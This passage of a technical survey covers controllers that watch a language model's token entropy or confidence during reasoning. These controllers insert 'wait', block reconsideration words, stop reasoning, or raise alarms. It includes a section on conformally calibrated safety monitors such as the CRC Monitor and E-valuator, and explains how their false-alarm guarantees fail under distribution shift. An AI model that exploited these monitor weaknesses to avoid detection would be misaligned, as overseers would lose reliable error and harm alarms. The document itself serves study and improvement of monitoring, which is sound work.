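| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.27 | Yes |
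| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.71 | No |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 3.27 | No |
| 25 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 | No |

The size of the jump does not affect when the trigger fires. If a share $f$ of the window is already at the higher level, the next token at that level is $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ standard deviations above the mean. This exceeds 4 only when $f$ is below 1/17, so in a window of 25, at most one token can already be at the higher level. The trigger therefore fires on the first two tokens of the passage and not again, even if the level stays high for another 500 tokens.

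The trigger can miss a gradual rise entirely. If entropy climbs by the same amount at every token, each new value is 1.8 standard deviations above the average of the previous 25, however steep the climb. When entropy has been very low, the trigger can instead fire on a token about which the model has almost no doubt. For example, a recent mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.005 give a threshold of only 0.025. Also requiring a minimum entropy would prevent these false alarms, and a second trigger on the windowed average, with a fixed or percentile threshold, would catch long passages of high entropy.

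### Extra conditions on the trigger

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided-RLVR*, combine a rolling threshold with several other conditions. Theirs is a training method. While a model practises on mathematics or programming problems, a small network sometimes raises the probability of a word such as "Wait", "Because" or "However" to 50%, so that the model tries lines of reasoning it would rarely choose alone. The trigger would work just as well in a controller that runs after training:

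```
fire only if
    the last token was . ? or !
    and the trace already has 3 earlier sentence ends
    and enough tokens have passed since the last insertion
    and H > max(last 3) + c * std(last 3)
```

Here `last 3` holds the entropies at the ends of the previous three sentences, and `c` is a constant. During training, the rule also adds a margin that grows over time, so interventions become rarer.

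Acting only at sentence boundaries keeps the inserted word out of the middle of a formula. It also means that the rule compares the first word of each sentence with earlier first words. The first word of a sentence is usually harder to predict than the second half of a number, so a threshold based on all recent tokens might fire at many ordinary sentence starts. The warm-up ensures that the rule has three values to compare with before it first acts. The minimum gap lets the model use one insertion before it gets another.

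The threshold is strict. If the last three boundary entropies were 0.9, 1.2 and 0.6 and the constant is 1, the next must exceed 1.44 to fire the trigger. Since the threshold is never below the largest of the three, the trigger can fire only when the current boundary has the highest entropy of the last four. If boundary entropies came in random order, it would fire at no more than a quarter of boundaries.

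Yang and colleagues tested the entropy condition by removing it and keeping the sentence-boundary rule. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with the full method solved 65.6% of 500 MATH problems per attempt. Without the entropy condition it solved 62.1%, the same as after ordinary training with no insertions, so all of the method's gain in single-attempt accuracy depended on using entropy to decide when to insert text. Removing the condition also made the model's entropy rise during training instead of settling. These scores compare models after thousands of training steps, in which bad insertions can have lasting effects, so a poorly chosen trigger could reduce accuracy less at run time. Yang and colleagues did not test the warm-up or the minimum gap separately.

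### How false alarms add up

A false-alarm rate that sounds low for one step can be high for a whole trace. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and the false alarms are independent, a solution with five sound steps gets through untouched with probability

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

So 23% of correct five-step solutions receive an intervention. Gao gives figures of 40% for ten steps and 64% for twenty. To keep the rate for a twenty-step solution at 5%, the rate per step must be about 0.26%. This is another reason to check only at sentence boundaries, since a trigger that checks 5,000 tokens has far more chances to raise a false alarm than one that checks 200 sentence ends.

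In practice, false alarms are rarely independent. In general, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of $n$ steps lies between the per-step rate $p$ and the smaller of $np$ and 1. A signal that mostly tracks difficulty will concentrate its false alarms on hard problems, so fewer sound traces will have any, but those that do may have several.

The rarity of errors creates a second difficulty. Suppose 5% of steps are wrong, and a monitor catches 80% of them while flagging 10% of sound steps. Out of 1,000 steps, 50 are wrong and the monitor flags 40 of those. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound ones. Its precision, the share of flags that point to a real error, is

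$$\frac{40}{40 + 95} \approx 30\%$$

Seven in ten interventions therefore interrupt sound reasoning. Catching every error would raise precision only to 34%, because sound steps far outnumber faulty ones and produce most of the flags. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% instead would raise precision to 81%.

Precision also changes over the course of a trace. In the medical reasoning study described earlier, 8.9% of steps in the first fifth of a trace contained errors, compared with 46.0% in the last fifth. At those rates, the same monitor's precision would be 44% at the start and 87% at the end. Early flags are therefore the least reliable, although correct ones would save the most tokens.

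### Why tuned thresholds disappoint

Developers usually choose a threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the best score, often on very few problems. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) chose a threshold this way for EAT, an existing method that uses entropy to decide when to stop reasoning. It compared four values between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-1}$ on 20 AIME problems, where one more correct answer raises accuracy by five percentage points, and kept the best.

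In a comparison of this size, chance alone can make one threshold look clearly better than the others. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 problems, whichever of four thresholds is used. Each score then has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the best of four independent scores will on average be about 11 points above the true accuracy. The noise is smaller when the model always solves some problems and never solves others, but the best score is still too high on average, and this bias grows with the number of thresholds tried. The developer can remove it by choosing the threshold on one set of problems and reporting the score on another.

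Mu and colleagues compared window lengths and values of $k$ for SRGen on the first 100 problems of MATH500, using only Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They recommend windows of 25 to 40 tokens and $k$ between 2.5 and 4. With smaller $k$, SRGen triggered very often for little extra gain, and with larger $k$ it missed important tokens. They used the same defaults across four models and six benchmarks, so they did not tune on AIME, but their MATH500 results include the 100 problems from the comparison.

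A properly chosen threshold can still fail when the model or decoding settings change. Mu and colleagues recorded traces with greedy decoding in which the entropy at the last step was about 0.0002 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.66 for Qwen3-32B. At temperature 0.6, the value for Qwen3-32B was 0.001. These single values are weak evidence of each model's average, but no fixed threshold could suit such a range.

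Temperature changes the computed entropy even when the logits are the same. The three-token example had an entropy of 0.83 at temperature 1 and 0.44 at temperature 0.5, so a threshold of 0.672 would trigger an intervention only at temperature 1. A controller can avoid this by computing entropy at temperature 1, whatever temperature the sampler uses. The sampled text will still differ between temperatures, and its entropy may differ as a result.

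The right threshold also depends on the task and the size of the model. *FlashMem* (2026) decides when to store a memory using attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. It found higher and more variable values in code generation and creative writing than in arithmetic and logic, so a value that signals confusion in a mathematics problem can be normal in a story. Larger models had lower attention entropy, so a threshold taken from a small model would trigger an intervention too rarely in a large one. Token entropy is a different measure, so these results may not carry over to it exactly.

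A threshold tuned on a full-precision model needs to be checked again if the model is quantised, meaning that its numbers are stored at lower precision to save memory and time. *ReSET* (2026) found that quantisation raised the entropy of tokens about which the model had been nearly certain, while in uncertain steps it lowered the entropy of tokens whose entropy had been above 2.0. Shifting the threshold by a constant cannot correct for both changes.

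Confidence can also stay the same while accuracy falls. *LEV* (2026) studied models that can run the same layers several times before answering, and stop early when they are confident. When one model answered after a single pass, 94.8% of its answers were correct on the calibration questions, but only 78.9% were correct on a different set. Its confidence in these answers was almost the same on both sets, so monitoring average confidence would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

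One fix that takes little work is to record unlabelled traces in the new setup and reset the threshold at the same percentile. This restores the share of steps on which the trigger fires, but not its precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. If the trigger fires on 10% of steps and only 1% of steps contain an error, its precision cannot exceed 10%.

*Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lowers its threshold when entropy is high compared with calibration data, so that uncertain steps are easier to correct. The paper points out that multiplying a threshold by a number below 1 lowers it only if the threshold is positive. Halving a threshold of −2 raises it to −1, which would make uncertain steps harder to correct.

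### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Some methods choose the threshold so that the false-alarm rate has a provable limit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, present a simple one, the CRC Monitor, named after conformal risk control. A separate verifier model scores each step as the main model writes it, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first step whose score $s_t$ falls below a threshold $\lambda$. The false-alarm rate is the probability that this happens anywhere in a run that ends in a correct answer:

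$$R(\lambda) = P(s_t < \lambda \text{ for some } t \mid \text{the answer is correct})$$

Counting false alarms by whole run accounts for how they add up over steps. An alarm on a wrong step then counts as false if the model later corrects the mistake, which is reasonable for a controller because the model needed no help in that run.

To set the threshold, the developer collects $n$ correct runs and measures the share $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ that would have triggered an alarm. The monitor uses the highest threshold that satisfies

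$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the limit on false alarms. With 99 correct runs and a limit of 20%, the threshold may set off at most 19 of them. The reason is a matter of ranks. Only the lowest score in a run decides whether it triggers an alarm. If a new correct run comes from the same source as the other 99, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest 20 places, which has a probability of 20%.

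This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer could have drawn. For a particular set of 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 13% to 28%, and it is above 20% for nearly half of such sets. A stronger guarantee keeps the rate below the limit with a stated confidence, usually 95%. In the example, the intervention could then trigger on at most 12 of the 99 runs.

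Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, derive how many correct runs the stronger version needs. For a limit $\alpha$ and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the minimum is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

With both at 5%, this gives 59 runs, and even then none of them can trigger an alarm at the chosen threshold. The runs must also be independent, so ten attempts at each of six problems do not count as 60. In one test, Gao had only 23 independent safe cases, too few even for a 10% limit, which needs 29. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao rightly does not count its false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

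This procedure is needed even when the confidence score is well calibrated. If 30% of runs with a score of 0.3 succeed, we still can't tell how many successful runs will drop below 0.3 at some point and trigger a false alarm under the rule "act below 0.3". The more often a controller checks the score, the more of these runs it will flag.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on MATH problems with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which solved 26%. With false alarms limited to 20%, the monitor caught about 75% of Haiku's wrong solutions and 80% of Mistral's, according to the news summary *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*. On average, the alarms came after about 40% of Haiku's reasoning and 35% of Mistral's.

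The same limit on false alarms gives very different precision for different models. If the false-alarm rate is exactly 20%, in 100 solutions by Haiku the monitor flags 7.5 of the 10 wrong ones and 18 of the 90 right ones, so only 29% of its alarms are correct, compared with 92% for Mistral. A guarantee on false alarms is therefore little help in deciding whether to act on a given alarm, and alarms are less trustworthy when the model is stronger.

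The guarantee also does not make a weak signal useful. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 20% of runs would satisfy a 20% false-alarm limit but catch only 20% of the errors. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the lowest token log-probability in each step, the monitor caught about 50% of Mistral's errors, down from over 90%, at a false-alarm limit near 30%. This is better than the 30% expected by chance but much worse than the verifier, which requires running a second model at every step.

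The CRC Monitor uses only the latest score, whereas E-valuator uses all the scores so far to estimate how much more likely they would be in a failing run than in a successful one. Evidence from many mildly bad steps can therefore add up, which the rolling rule fails to detect in a long uncertain passage. If this likelihood ratio were known exactly, raising an alarm whenever it reached $1/\alpha$ (20 for a 5% limit) would keep the guarantee without a calibrated threshold. But the ratio is an estimate, and this version exceeded both the 5% and 10% limits in the tests with Mistral. A second version also calibrates the threshold.

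Across six datasets, Sadhuka and colleagues found that using the history caught more failures than applying a threshold to the raw scores. Schirmer and colleagues found little difference on mathematics, where the simple threshold also reacted earlier. The history helped more on conversations designed to provoke harmful replies, where E-valuator, which uses the history, caught 54% of the harmful ones and the CRC Monitor caught 32%. However, E-valuator's alarms came about twice as late.

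*Thought calibration* applies a related guarantee to the decision to stop reasoning. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, trained a probe on a model's hidden states to predict whether the answer it would give now matches the one it would give after its full reasoning. The model stops once the prediction, averaged over ten steps, crosses a threshold. To choose the threshold, they use Learn-then-Test, a general method that treats each candidate as a hypothesis to test. It starts with the most cautious threshold and computes how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were at the limit:

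$$p(\lambda) = P\big(\text{Binom}(n, \epsilon) \le n\hat{R}(\lambda)\big)$$

If a threshold's true error rate were exactly at the 10% limit, it would typically produce about 45 errors on 450 calibration examples. The probability of 30 or fewer would be about 0.01, so a threshold that produced only 30 would pass. The method then tries the next, less cautious threshold and stops at the first failure. Because the order is set in advance, trying many thresholds does not weaken the guarantee, as trying twenty and keeping the best would.

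Wu and colleagues used 500 questions to train the probe, 450 to calibrate it and 50 to test it. With three models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, the method cut thinking tokens by up to 60% with little loss of accuracy. The saving was at most 20% on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH500, which differ from the calibration questions. The probe that worked predicted whether the answer would stay the same with more thinking. Stopping early based on its prediction probably will not change the answer, though the answer may still be wrong. Another probe, which predicted whether the answer was correct, was overconfident. Some problems remain unsolved however long the model thinks, so even the most cautious threshold for that probe does not guarantee a low error rate.

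The certified threshold can use signals other than confidence. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) tests several signals, including answer confidence, a probe and the number of tokens so far, and keeps the most efficient one that passes. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) reports that no single signal was the most efficient at every level of risk. That paper uses a fixed token limit, certified in the same way, as the baseline for more sophisticated rules.

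All these guarantees assume that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and a change of model, prompt, temperature or type of problem can break that assumption without warning. In Gao's agent tests, the calibration and test sets used the same model and settings but different user tasks. Thresholds certified to keep the false alarm rate below 10% produced 14 and 15 false alarms in 75 cases (18.7% and 20.0%). For the 18.7% result, Gao calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the two sets were alike.

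Intervening breaks the assumption that new runs resemble the calibration runs. The limit on false alarms still holds for the first alarm, because up to that point the run is the same as it would have been without a controller. Afterwards, the trace contains inserted text or tokens drawn at a different temperature, which the calibration runs did not contain. The thresholds for later interventions therefore have no guarantee unless the developer calibrates on runs with interventions. Wu and colleagues leave open how to calibrate methods that steer reasoning rather than stop it.

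## Inserting a cue to reconsider or to stop

When a trigger fires, the action that takes the least compute is to insert a cue, which is text that carries no information about the problem. The best-known cue is "Wait", which s1 appended whenever the model was about to end its reasoning. Because a cue adds no information, it can only help if the model is able to find its mistake but would otherwise have carried on. When confidence is high, a controller can also block words such as "Wait" or end the reasoning, to save tokens without losing accuracy.

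### Inserting "wait" after a drop in confidence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Believe Your Model*, describe SelfStepConf, a controller that inserts "wait" only when confidence drops. It treats every blank line in the trace as the end of a step. At each token $i$, it takes the 20 most likely candidates and averages their negative log-probabilities:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{20} \sum_{j=1}^{20} \ln P_i(j)$$

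A high value means that the model is confident. Of the 20 candidates, 19 are alternatives to the favourite, and the less likely they are, the larger their negative log-probabilities and the higher the average. If all 20 have a probability of 5%, $C_i$ is 3.0, its lowest possible value. If the favourite has 99% and the other 19 share the remaining 1% equally, it is 7.2.

The confidence of a step, $C_m$, is the average over its tokens. SelfStepConf compares it with a reference level $\tau$, which starts at the confidence of the first step. The trigger fires when two conditions hold:

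$$C_m < 0.8\,\tau \quad \text{and} \quad C_m < C_{m-1}$$

After every step that does not fire the trigger, the controller moves the reference a fifth of the way towards the latest value, so that $\tau$ becomes $0.8\,\tau + 0.2\,C_m$. After a step that does fire it, $\tau$ stays the same. Here is an invented example:

| Step | Confidence | Reference | 80% of reference | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
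| 1 | 15.0 | None yet | None yet | No |
| 2 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 12.0 | No |
| 3 | 11.0 | 14.8 | 11.8 | Yes |
| 4 | 11.5 | 14.8 | 11.8 | No, confidence rose |
| 5 | 11.2 | 14.1 | 11.3 | Yes |

Confidence at step 4 is still below the limit, but the controller does not intervene because confidence is recovering. Step 4 also lowers the reference, so if confidence stays low for long enough, the controller treats that level as normal.

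The controller inserts the word "wait" at the start of the next step, right after the blank line. It swaps the probability of "wait" with that of the most likely token, then selects the top token. The swap leaves the 20 largest probability values unchanged, so the insertion does not itself register as a drop in confidence.

Yang and colleagues tested SelfStepConf on 318 questions from four mathematics competitions and GPQA, with 64 runs per question. It raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B from 66.0% to 67.1%. All 16 models improved, by 0.01 to 2.5 points, and Qwen3-8B gained the most (57.1% to 59.6%). The weakest models gained almost nothing. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B without thinking have identical SelfStepConf scores on four of the five benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.

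The controller acted rarely. With the DeepSeek model, it inserted "wait" an average of 1.6 times per trace, in traces of about 15,700 tokens. The number of insertions depended heavily on the trigger level. On HMMT 2025, one of the competitions, there were 0.2 insertions per trace at a level of 70%, 2.7 at the chosen level of 80%, and 26 at 90%.

The one-point gain for the DeepSeek model may be too high. Accuracy was 66.3% even when the trigger level was so low that the controller almost never acted, so some of the difference from 66.0% is noise. At the 80% level, Yang and colleagues tried nine settings for how fast the reference moves. Eight scored between 65.6% and 66.35%, no better than never intervening. They adopted the ninth, which scored 67.1%, but chose it using the same questions on which they reported the gain. The consistent improvement across the other models is better evidence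 that the method has an effect, since the published tuning used only the DeepSeek model.

The definition of a step also matters. Ending steps at every line break instead of every blank line brought accuracy back to 66.0%. Checking at fixed intervals of 256 to 2,048 tokens gave 62.7% to 65.0%, and checking at high-entropy tokens, using the 0.672 threshold from the work on forking tokens, gave 63.1%. Fixed intervals can interrupt a calculation, but the 2,048-token version inserted only 0.4 cues per trace and still scored 3.3 points below plain generation, so something else may have differed between the runs.

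A cue can also greatly increase the number of steps in a trace without making it much longer. With greedy decoding, Qwen3-8B's average number of steps on HMMT 2025 rose from 50 to 623 under SelfStepConf, but its token count rose by only 13%. Such short steps suggest that the model sometimes started repeating itself.

### How much the wording matters

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with four different cues, again using the DeepSeek model. The averages weight every question equally, so GPQA, with 198 of the 318 questions, counts for more than the four competitions combined.

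| Benchmark | "wait" | "Wait" | "Hmm" | "Alternatively" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 59.2% | 58.9% | 59.5% | 58.8% |
| GPQA | 62.7% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 82.9% | 85.5% | 84.9% | 83.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 75.1% | 73.8% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| BRUMO 2025 | 79.8% | 79.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Average | 67.1% | 66.9% | 66.8% | 66.9% |

The averages differ by less than 0.3 points, well within the variation expected from random sampling. No cue was best on every benchmark. Capitalized "Wait" beat lower-case "wait" by more than two points on AIME 2024 but trailed it on the other four benchmarks. A developer who tested cues on a single benchmark could easily choose one that had no real advantage.

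The result suggests that developers should focus on when to insert a cue rather than on which of these words to use. The meaning of the inserted text may still matter, because all four cues prompt the model to reconsider, and the comparison has no neutral word, such as "Next", to show whether any forced word would have the same effect. Meaning clearly matters for some decisions, since the sentences of doubt made models more likely to call a tool.

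Yang and colleagues also measured how often a model solved a question at least once in several attempts. SelfStepConf helped with one attempt, but the advantage disappeared as the number of attempts grew. One would expect this from a cue that contains no information, because it makes the model somewhat more likely to find answers it could already reach but does not help it find others.

### Changes of direction that the model makes itself

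Reasoning models often write "wait" without a controller inserting it. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million traces to see whether these moments help. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B with reinforcement learning and collected traces throughout training. All three models were given MATH500 problems, and the smallest was also given cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o labelled a trace as changing direction only if it contained both a phrase such as "wait" and a real change of plan, such as a new method or a corrected claim.

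Only 6.3% of traces contained such a change of direction, and those traces were usually less accurate. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B was right in 28.2% of the traces with a change of direction and 66.1% of those without. Most of this gap reflects the difficulty of the problems. Between traces on the same problem, the gap was about 8 percentage points instead of 38. The remaining gap does not show that changing direction causes failure, because a model may change direction when its reasoning is already going badly.

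Crosswords were the exception. The smallest model was right in 20.1% of traces with a change and 9.6% of those without, but the difference was not statistically significant after the same adjustment. Changes were not reliably useful even when uncertainty was high. Among the 20% of mathematics traces with the highest entropy, those with a change were 7.4 points less accurate than those without.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also looked for cases that would deserve the name of insight. The model had to have mostly failed a problem at all earlier stages of training, rarely changed direction on it before, and then done better in the traces where it did. With the smallest model at temperature 0.7, 92 of 16,000 combinations of problem and training stage met a lenient version of this test, or 0.6%.

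### A cue that starts a second attempt

The same study then tested a cue. The model first finished its answer as usual. The researchers then queried it again with the same settings and an added sentence: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." They sorted the answers by the average entropy of the first attempt. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH500 were:

| First attempt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
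|---|---|---|---|
| 20% with the highest entropy | 19.7% | 35.1% | 15.4 points |
| The other 80% | 35.9% | 41.8% | 5.8 points |
| All | 32.7% | 40.4% | 7.7 points |

The gains were much smaller on crosswords, at 1.0 point for the most uncertain answers and 0.4 for the rest. On the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved, the cue made practically no difference.

The cue comes after a complete answer, so this experiment mainly tests whether to ask for a second attempt, rather than whether to intervene during generation. A second attempt can take as many tokens as the first. The traces were also short. The mathematics prompt set a limit of 750 tokens, about a twentieth of the length of those in the SelfStepConf experiments, so the model had little room to check its work the first time.

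The gain also hides many changes for the worse. In the main comparison of 320,000 pairs of mathematics answers, the second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. Dividing the corrections by the number of answers that were wrong at first gives the recovery rate, $r$. Dividing the spoiled answers by the number that were right at first gives the disruption rate, $d$. If $a$ is the accuracy of the first attempt, the change in accuracy is

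$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,d$$

The cue therefore helps only when $a$ is below $r/(r+d)$, the break-even accuracy. The counts for the three models give these rates on MATH500:

| Model | First-attempt accuracy | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Break-even accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 23.3% | 22.8% | 51% | +8.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 33.9% | 16.8% | 67% | +6.0 points |
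| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 21.8% | 37.1% | 37% | −4.2 points |

For the smallest model, a second attempt was about as likely to make a right answer wrong as to correct a wrong one. It raised accuracy because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Llama 3.1-8B lost accuracy, even though more than half of its first answers were wrong, because it changed so large a share of its right answers to wrong ones. The paper's claim that a reconsideration cue reliably improves accuracy under high uncertainty is therefore too strong for models in general. Before using a cue, a developer should measure how often the model corrects wrong answers and how often it makes right answers wrong.

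The same arithmetic explains most of the difference in gain between the uncertain answers and the rest. If the smallest model's overall recovery and disruption rates applied equally to both groups, the gain would be about 14 points for the most uncertain 20% and 7 for the others, close to the 15.4 and 5.8 that the researchers found. On this reading, entropy is useful because high-entropy answers are more often wrong, and the model need not be any better at correcting them.

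The paper's regressions give conflicting results on this point. One analysis used three wordings of the cue on the final version of the smallest model and controlled for whether the first answer was correct. In it, a one-standard-deviation increase in entropy multiplied the odds of a correct second answer by between 2.2 and 2.5. A larger analysis of 464,000 pairs, with similar controls, found no significant effect in mathematics, and for Llama 3.1-8B higher entropy was associated with slightly worse second answers.

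Some of the gain for uncertain answers may also come from rerunning the problem rather than from the cue. A run can have high entropy partly by chance, for instance because the sampler picked an odd token early on, and a fresh run would then tend to do better even without a cue. Measuring this effect would require a second attempt without the added sentence, but d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compare the cued attempt only with the first one.

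### Blocking reconsideration when confidence is high

The opposite problem is a model that has found the right answer and keeps checking it. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*, address it with a controller known as CGRS. At every blank line, the controller requests a trial answer, averages the token entropy over it and converts the average $\bar{H}$ into a certainty between 0 and 1:

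$$C = 1 - \frac{\bar{H}}{\ln V}$$

The divisor, $\ln V$, is the maximum entropy. When the certainty is above 0.9, the controller starts blocking words such as "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". It does this by giving them a very low logit, with probability

$$p = \max\left(0, \frac{C - 0.9}{0.1}\right)$$

At a certainty of 0.95, it blocks these words at half of the tokens, chosen at random. The model remains free to continue reasoning.

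A certainty of 0.9 is a lenient standard. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it corresponds to an average entropy of 1.19 nats. If the trial answer is one token and the model is evenly split between two options, the entropy is 0.69 nats and the certainty is 0.94. The controller then blocks reconsideration 42% of the time, even though the model favors neither option.

Huang and colleagues compared CGRS with several other ways of shortening traces. DEER stops the reasoning when a trial answer is confident, and Dynasor stops it when several trial answers in a row agree. TALE puts a token budget in the prompt. The accuracies below are averages over AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH500 and GPQA.

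| Method | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Tokens saved | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.5% | 0% | 75.3% | 0% |
| CGRS | 72.5% | 38.1% | 75.9% | 29.3% |
| DEER | 68.0% | 43.0% | 68.2% | 41.6% |
| Dynasor | 70.4% | 23.8% | 75.2% | 23.0% |
| TALE | 65.2% | 32.7% | 77.2% | 16.7% |

Across seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, CGRS cut token use by 18.5% to 41.9%. It lost less accuracy than DEER, possibly because blocking a few words interferes less with the reasoning than stopping it. If the model is confident in a wrong trial answer, DEER ends the run with that answer, while CGRS lets the model continue reasoning, so it can still find the mistake.

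The two-point loss for Qwen3-4B is hard to interpret because the average gives each benchmark equal weight. Accuracy fell by 5.0 points on AMC 2023 (six of 120 answers) and by 3.3 points on AIME 2024 (three of 90). It fell by 1.4 points on MATH500, a much larger set, and rose by 1.7 on GPQA.

NoWait, from *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), is a simpler method that uses no confidence signal. It blocks a list of words throughout generation, including "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", and also common words such as "but", "however", "maybe" and "check". It shortened traces by 13% to 31% in tests of QwQ-32B, Phi4-Reasoning-Plus and Qwen3-32B on problems from AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Accuracy rose by up to 6.0 points in five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and fell by no more than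 2.3 points in the other four.

Some of the improvements may come from shorter traces rather than better reasoning, because the experiment counted an answer as wrong if the model was still reasoning after 32,768 tokens. The models still checked their work when the words were blocked. In one example, Qwen3-32B still rejected an invalid solution to its equation, but in fewer words.

NoWait did worse on problems with images, lowering the accuracy of both vision models tested on all four image benchmarks. The largest drop was on EMMA-mini, a set of visual reasoning problems, where Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5% and its traces became 60% shorter. This model's traces were already short, at about 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, so a larger share of its checking may have been useful.

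These results raise doubt about whether CGRS needs its confidence signal. In multiple-choice tests by Ozaki and colleagues, trial answers were little better than chance as a signal. If blocking the same words everywhere also preserves accuracy in mathematics, CGRS may work mainly because most of the checking it removes is redundant. The two papers used different word lists and mostly different models, so comparing their savings cannot settle the question. A direct test would block the same words at the same rate as CGRS, but at random moments.

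### Ending the reasoning

A controller can also insert a cue to stop, usually the end-of-thinking marker. Entropy After Think (EAT) adds this marker to a copy of the trace at intervals and measures the entropy of the next-token prediction. The controller ends the reasoning when the variance of these measurements, computed with a moving average, falls below a threshold. On MATH500 and AIME 2025, EAT cut token use by roughly 13% to 21% without reducing accuracy.

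EAT's rule stops reasoning once the entropy has settled, even at a high value, so it also stops a model that stays equally unsure for thousands of tokens. This makes sense for saving tokens, since more reasoning isn't changing the model's uncertainty, but the final answer may well be wrong. A controller that could help the model should intervene when entropy stays high instead of stopping.

*Think Just Enough* (2025) uses the level of entropy instead. Its method averages token entropy over a stretch of reasoning and stops the model when the average is below a threshold, which the developer sets for each model from a few example problems. The paper reports that this cuts computation by 25% to 50% while maintaining accuracy. The signal worked for reasoning models but not for Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, so low entropy may not mean the same thing in every model.

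Stopping is riskier than blocking a word because the model can no longer correct itself. But when stopping works, it saves more tokens because it removes the rest of the trace.

### Why adding and blocking "wait" can both work

Adding "wait" improves accuracy in some papers, while removing it barely reduces accuracy in others. These findings are compatible because reconsidering can correct a wrong answer, but when the current answer is already right, it can only waste tokens or replace the answer with a wrong one.

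If the recovery and disruption rates are both 23%, close to the values for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the formula for the change in accuracy gives a gain of about 14 points from a cue to reconsider when 20% of current answers are right. It gives no change at 50% and a drop of about 21 points at 95%. Real disruption rates are probably lower when a model is confident, so the drop at 95% is likely to be smaller, but the cue still lowers accuracy.

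The two groups also have different goals. SelfStepConf aims to raise accuracy, and it left the DeepSeek model's traces about as long as before. CGRS and NoWait aim to shorten traces without lowering accuracy. A method can do this even with a poor confidence signal, as long as most of the reasoning it removes would not have changed the answer. Raising accuracy is harder because the controller has to find runs that are going wrong and the model then has to repair them without help.

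In principle, one controller could both add "wait" when the model's confidence falls and block it when a trial answer is confident. It would handle confident mistakes badly, because it would never prompt the model to reconsider them and would suppress the model's own attempts to correct them. A developer who cares more about accuracy than about saving compute should therefore be more reluctant to block reconsideration than to prompt it.

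The table below lists the main choices. The benefits were observed on the models and tasks described above and may not hold for others.

| State of the run | Cue or action | Expected benefit | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in a step drops well below its recent level | Insert "wait" at the start of the next step | About 1 point of accuracy, often less | Interrupted sound reasoning, or repetitive short steps |
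| The answer is complete, entropy is high and the model is often wrong | Ask for a second attempt with a reconsideration sentence | 15 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B in mathematics | Spoiled right answers, up to a second full answer's worth of tokens, and a net loss for some models |
| The answer is complete, entropy is low and the model is usually right | Leave it alone | No extra tokens and no spoiled answers | Confident mistakes remain |
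| The trial answer is confident but the model keeps checking | Block words such as "Wait" | 29% to 38% fewer tokens for Qwen3-4B and 8B | Lost corrections, especially on visual problems if the block is constant |
| The entropy after an end-of-thinking marker has settled at a low level | End the reasoning | Roughly 13% to 21% fewer tokens | No chance of a late correction |
| The entropy has settled at a high level | Give a hint or outside help instead of a cue | A cue offers little, since the model has no new information | More tokens spent on a problem that the model cannot solve alone |

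## Inserting a hint or calling for outside help

A hint adds information about the problem or how to solve it, such as a corrected equation or a suggestion to use code. It can therefore help with a problem that the model would keep failing on its own, whereas a cue can only prompt the model to use what it already has. FLARE took this information from retrieved documents, and other systems get it from a stronger model, a person or a code interpreter. Every source takes extra time or compute, and a wrong hint can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

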